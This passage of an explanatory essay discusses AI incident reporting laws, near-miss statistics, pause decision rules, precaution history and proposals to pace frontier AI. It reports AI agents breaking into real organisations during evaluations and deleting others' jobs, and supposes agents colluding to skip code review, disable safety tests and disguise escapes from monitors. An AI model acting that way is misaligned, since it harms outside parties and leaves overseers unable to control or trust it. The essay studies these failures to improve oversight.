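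AI companies have no equivalent body, but disclosure can serve some of the same purpose. After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that staff had found three break-ins by the next day. The company had contacted two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything, so a scheme that relied on victims' reports would have missed both break-ins.

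Confidential reporting would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a few details could reveal which one had the problem, along with some of its trade secrets. Companies might report to a body that shares only the general pattern, but other companies would then have fewer details to help them look for the same problem in their own models.

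The law mostly covers incidents that have already done harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injury or death caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

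Because the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, any duty to report it in California would probably have depended on the deception clause, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the required sense. California's law would almost certainly not cover an agent that leaves odd notes for others, as happened in May. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened.

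Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained powers to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Reporting most near misses therefore remains voluntary in both the United States and Europe.

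### More danger or more honesty?

Suppose a company's near-miss reports rise from 50 to 100 in a year, and staff used to report half of all near misses. If they still report half, near misses have doubled from 100 to 200, which is alarming. If they now report all of them, there are still 100 near misses, and the rise is excellent news because it comes from better reporting. A regulator that punishes companies for high numbers will mostly encourage them to report less. NASA warns users of its database not to infer how common a problem is from how often people report it.

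Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs can also mislead. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 runs. BTW Media points out that these runs differed in model, date, task and opportunity, and that four of the six affected runs attacked the same organisation, so the ratio is not a failure rate. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

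Repeating a test gives a better estimate of how often models take unauthorised action, though only for that test. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times in late July, using several models and deliberately allowing internet access. In ten runs, or about 8%, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions.

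Comparing two independent searches can help show whether a rise in reported near misses comes from more danger or more honest reporting. Suppose staff report 30 near misses in a month, while reviewers who haven't seen those reports find 20 in the records, and 10 cases appear on both lists. Staff reported half of the reviewers' cases, so they probably report about half of all cases, which puts the total near 60. If reports rise the next month and staff have also reported a larger share of the reviewers' cases, they are probably reporting more honestly. The estimate will be too low if the searches aren't truly independent and both groups tend to catch the same obvious cases.

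### Searching old records for a new pattern

Nobody can search for a kind of failure before they have thought of it. Once they have, they may find months of examples in old records. The search comes too late to help the first victims, but it can give useful lead time before the next incident.

Such an effort can easily fall short, as Anthropic's first search did. The company wanted to disclose its findings quickly and used AI agents to look for runs with internet access, but the agents overlooked a set of transcripts. Preparing for an outside investigation by METR improved the search. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, the one from January.

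Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a sensible but weak check. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴). The four incidents were also alike, since they came from tests built by the same outside partner.

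A more careful reading of old records can also change the conclusion. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more tests it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. The same statements can mislead an automatic search. One set of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated made its actions look harmless.

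Anthropic's August risk report disclosed another problem that had gone unnoticed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

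Nothing had been set aside for review at the time, so Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the stored conversations for everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

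That is probably right, but the sample of 30 supports it only weakly. If 20 of the 378 had been genuine misuse disguised as an exercise, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 18% of the time. Reading all 378 would have settled that doubt with modest extra effort.

The gap is most worrying because it casts doubt on earlier assurances. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February while the gap was open, rated the risk as very low and did not consider these platforms. The company has now raised that rating to low, and writes that the discovery makes it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" exist. The gap was a missing safeguard, so it could be found by checking whether the safeguard was running, but not by better capability tests.

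Mowshowitz similarly questions Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models behaved very badly, partly because it monitors their transcripts. Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

A search also requires records of what agents did. In another case from the August report, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring had not covered that agent.

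Outside investigators help partly because they have less reason to stop looking. An independent researcher, for example, found further traces of the May activity at Hugging Face. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had six days on site. Wider access does not guarantee answers to every question. The US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic to ask again whether anyone there or at its testing partner had seen anything odd before 23 July, a question the company had not addressed. To answer it, people at both organisations would have to say what they noticed, even if transcripts show what the models did.

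### One anomaly, followed through

Suppose that on 3 March an AI agent at a company skips the required tests and approves another agent's code change because that agent left a comment asking it to. The change is harmless, and an engineer happens to see the exchange.

The company keeps a map of milestones, with arrows leading from "agents cooperate in ways nobody asked for" to several worse things, such as evading code review and sharing passwords. The engineer therefore sends the case to the safety team the same day. Without the map, the case would probably have gone into a list of software bugs. The safety team still has to judge how worried to be.

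In January the team wrote down a 2% chance of a serious incident by the end of September, and a 20% chance that someone would see agents cooperating like this by the end of March. If someone saw such cooperation, the chance of an incident would rise to 6%, and if nobody did, it would fall to 1% (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%). Someone has now seen it, so the team starts from 6%. Because the forecast was written beforehand, nobody can claim that everyone expected such behaviour and it means nothing, or that it proves a disaster is coming.

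The engineer also files a near-miss report with a confidential body that several companies share. Two other companies have reported similar cases, and in one of them the agents later switched off a safety test. Three reports are too few to show how common the behaviour is, but the team can use them to decide what to look for next.

The team searches the past six months of records from 200 projects. It finds similar requests between agents in 20 of them, the earliest in November. Agents later switched off a test in four of those 20 projects (20%) and in nine of the other 180 (5%). The requests seem to be a warning sign that agents will disable tests, though larger projects may have more of both. An outside investigator reads a random 20 of the 180 and finds one request that the search missed because the agent had worded it differently. If that sample is typical, the search missed requests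 in about nine of the 180 projects.

The team has reason to lower its January forecast of 6%, because the behaviour had been going on since November without a serious incident, and reason to raise it, because the behaviour appears to be linked with disabled tests. It writes a new forecast and adds one about disabled tests in the next 50 projects. If September passes without a serious incident, the team will learn little about whether 6% was accurate, since that figure already implied a 94% chance of no incident. The forecast about disabled tests could show within weeks whether the sign is worth acting on.

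## Deciding before the evidence is clear

A warning sign can be worth acting on even if it is probably a false alarm. Acting pays on average when:

chance of harm > cost of acting / loss that acting is expected to avert

Suppose pausing an agent run costs $1 million and halves the chance of an incident that would cost $500 million. If the chance without a pause is 0.4%, the expected loss is $2 million, and pausing saves half of that, which equals its cost. Above 0.4%, pausing saves more than it costs on average.

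In the earlier example of a company reviewing 100,000 anomalies, a flag was right 1.8% of the time, more than four times the break-even chance. If the company pauses for 100 such flags, it spends $100 million and saves about $450 million (1.8 × $250 million). About 98 of the 100 pauses prove unnecessary, and in hindsight each of those will look like a waste of $1 million.

The company can also use the rule to decide how lenient its review should be. Moving from the strict review to the original one catches 40 more true precursors and flags about 4,500 more harmless anomalies. Each extra flag has a 0.9% chance of being right, so pausing for them saves more than it costs. Moving from the original review to the lenient one catches only nine more precursors and flags almost 15,000 more harmless anomalies. These extra flags are right only 0.06% of the time, and pausing for them would cost about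 $15 billion and save $2.25 billion. This loss is easy to miss because the lenient review's flags are right 0.5% of the time on average, which seems just high enough to justify pausing.

### Where the rule strains

People can easily overestimate how much a pause will help. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 to rebuild the package store, but its agents were back on the internet by the day after the restart. If a pause averts only 5% of the expected loss instead of half, the break-even chance rises to 4%, and a flag that is right 1.8% of the time no longer justifies pausing.

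The company often doesn't know the probability, but it only has to judge whether it is above 0.4%. Someone who thinks that 0.1% and 5% are equally likely should act as if the chance were 2.55%, so uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. The decision is harder when people start with very different estimates. Two groups of forecasters, for example, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. If a precaution cost 1% of the loss it would avert, the first group should take it and the second should refuse, and both would be applying the rule correctly.

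The rule also assumes that whoever bears a loss can recover from it. A company that could be bankrupted by a single incident has reason to pay more for protection than the rule suggests, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose without it. Human extinction has no sensible price, and nobody would be left to recover from it. Irreversibility is also a reason to delay some steps. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't recall the copies after publication.

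Repeated false alarms wear down trust, as David Elazar found in Israel in 1973, and the $1 million cost of a pause doesn't include this. If each pause also costs $2 million in lost trust, the break-even chance is 1.2% and the flag still justifies a pause. If the lost trust costs $4 million, the break-even chance is 2% and the flag no longer justifies one. Nobody knows the real cost, but a company could probably lower it by telling staff beforehand that about 98 in 100 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, so that they don't treat each one as a blunder.

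### An older form of the evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission that studied the motor car in its early years and thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

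In Collingridge's version, acting also becomes more expensive while people wait. Suppose a company's engineers come to depend on a model, so that pausing it costs $20 million instead of $1 million. The chance of an incident at which pausing breaks even then rises from 0.4% to 8%. If better evidence has meanwhile raised the company's estimate of that chance from 1.8% to 5%, pausing is no longer worth the cost, even though it was when the estimate was lower.

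Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct, and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards on which people waited too long to act. Each case study examines when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do. For asbestos, the first clear warning came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The agency points out that the costs of prevention usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, come later and are spread more widely. A manufacturer therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose a precaution than its future victims have to demand one.

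A second volume, in 2013, also looked at the opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm. According to a review by Irish Environment, critics of regulation had compiled many examples of needless scares, which some called "eco-myths" or "environmental hoaxes". In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 of these alleged false alarms and found that only four had been false alarms: a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu in the United States, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

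Critics had picked out the 88 cases, so the result shows that they were usually wrong about their own examples. It does not show that fewer than 5% of all warnings are false, because nobody counted all the warnings that regulators received, and some of the unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms.

The choice of cases in the main reports has a similar weakness. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that most are "false negatives", in which a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. The case writers started from hazards known to be serious and worked back to the first warning, much as ecologists once tested their indicators only on populations that had collapsed. Someone who knows how many people asbestos killed is also likely to find the 1898 warning more convincing than a reader did at the time. The cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often equally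 good warnings proved to be false alarms.

Other critics regard precaution as a crude way to kill off new technologies, according to a commentary from Cambridge Network. The agency's point about invisible victims can also support these critics, because the people who would have benefited from a delayed technology are hard to identify too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives the personal example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

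The swine flu campaign shows how a reasonable worry can lead to an excessive response. In early 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the army base. Several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and the campaign stopped in December. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. That would have kept much of the protection and avoided most of the harm, although a fast-moving virus might have infected many people before the vaccine reached them.

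### Steps that can be reversed

An AI company also has options that fall between carrying on and stopping everything. The table gives three invented responses to the risk of the same $500 million incident. The last column shows how likely the incident must be for each response to be worth its extra cost over the previous one.

| Response | Cost | Share of expected loss averted | Worth the extra cost above |
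|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the agents' network access for a day | $50,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pause the run | $1 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| Stop all similar runs for two weeks | $40 million | 80% | 26% |

A single flag has a 1.8% chance of being right, which is enough to justify pausing the run. Flags from two independent teams raise the chance to about 24%, just too low to justify a general stop, and a third would easily justify one. The company can therefore start by pausing the run and move to a general stop as evidence arrives, as long as the incident develops slowly enough.

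Preparation makes these steps quicker to take. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops jobs if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A quick halt limits the damage done after the order is given, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to give it.

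People need a safety margin where stopping takes longer. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who can see the edge shouldn't wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Häggström puts the driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), and concludes that the only safe choice is to stop the car. The two drivers need different margins because only one can measure the distance to the edge. AI companies are somewhere in between, since they can measure some dangerous abilities fairly well and others hardly at all.

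### Requiring evidence of safety first

A company can also reverse the burden of proof, so that work stops unless someone shows that it is safe. A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This rule would apply whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger, unlike if-then commitments, which require protections once a model reaches a specified ability.

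The documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it, and monitors it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team then writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The senior reviewers, who include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

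Suppose a developer argues that agents escape from their test environment in 1% of runs and that a monitor misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 2,000. But if agents that escape also tend to disguise what they are doing, the monitor might miss half of the escapes, and the figure becomes one in 200. A good dissenter would find that connection and also check that the monitor is switched on, since OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on the evaluations that led to the July break-in.

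OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from established safety engineering, also finds the AI field's current approach limited.

Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might favour some companies over others. A rule that only blocks dangerous deployments would not stop people from stealing the methods for building a model, and it would give companies a reason to avoid tests in which their models might misbehave.

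OpenAI's plan addresses part of this because it covers training as well as deployment. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. If nobody can make a sound case for a dangerous model, reviewers who apply the rule honestly will block every such model, and the company will be strongly tempted to accept a weaker argument. Three senior employees with vetoes may resist, but they all work for the company that wants to proceed. A written case would at least leave a dated record of what they assumed.

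### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule that does not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants to limit the speed at which AI improves AI. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Everyone could see when the period began and ended, without having to agree on how much AI had accelerated research.

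The wait would also give outsiders time to examine a model before it affects its successors. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 60 days would leave time to respond to the result. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment, and METR might not finish measuring in that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems.

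Many critics think the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. Postponing the training run gains only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The gain is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

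Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They may also be too generous, because Lifland assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many slightly better models and argue that none of them qualified.

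Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research to make models more capable, a limit that governments could adjust. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year, which they think would probably not be enough. The cap would also require much more intrusive checks than a waiting period.

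### Capture and the cost of delay

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His criticism is fair for any paperwork that applies equally to a start-up and to Anthropic. It applies less well to the waiting period, because a firm that adapts an existing model for its own business isn't advancing the frontier and so wouldn't have to wait.

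Westover uses the same term for a different fear, that safety reviews will end up approving dangerous work. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks and Westover could both be right if a law burdened small firms and let the largest ones continue dangerous work. Lawmakers could spare small firms by exempting models well behind the frontier, and could rely less on reviewers by setting fixed limits such as a waiting period.

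The harm from delay is harder to estimate. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be difficult to restart after a pause, so a pause might mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. By contrast, Katja Grace thinks the danger of regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the danger of regulating it too little, and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

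In terms of the decision rule, they disagree mainly about how much would be lost by acting. If a pause would end AI development for good, it is one of the least reversible steps available, so the case for cautious, reversible steps counts against it. If development would resume within a few years, the loss would be a few years of benefits, including cures for people who are ill now.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder if development resumes later in worse conditions. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development,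 but complains that nobody has worked out how to do it in practice.

Anthropic's experiment may provide some evidence about the cost of short waits. The company's share price rose by about 8% on the morning it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, only weeks after it had sold shares to the public. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors who tolerate a two-week wait might react very differently to a year-long one.
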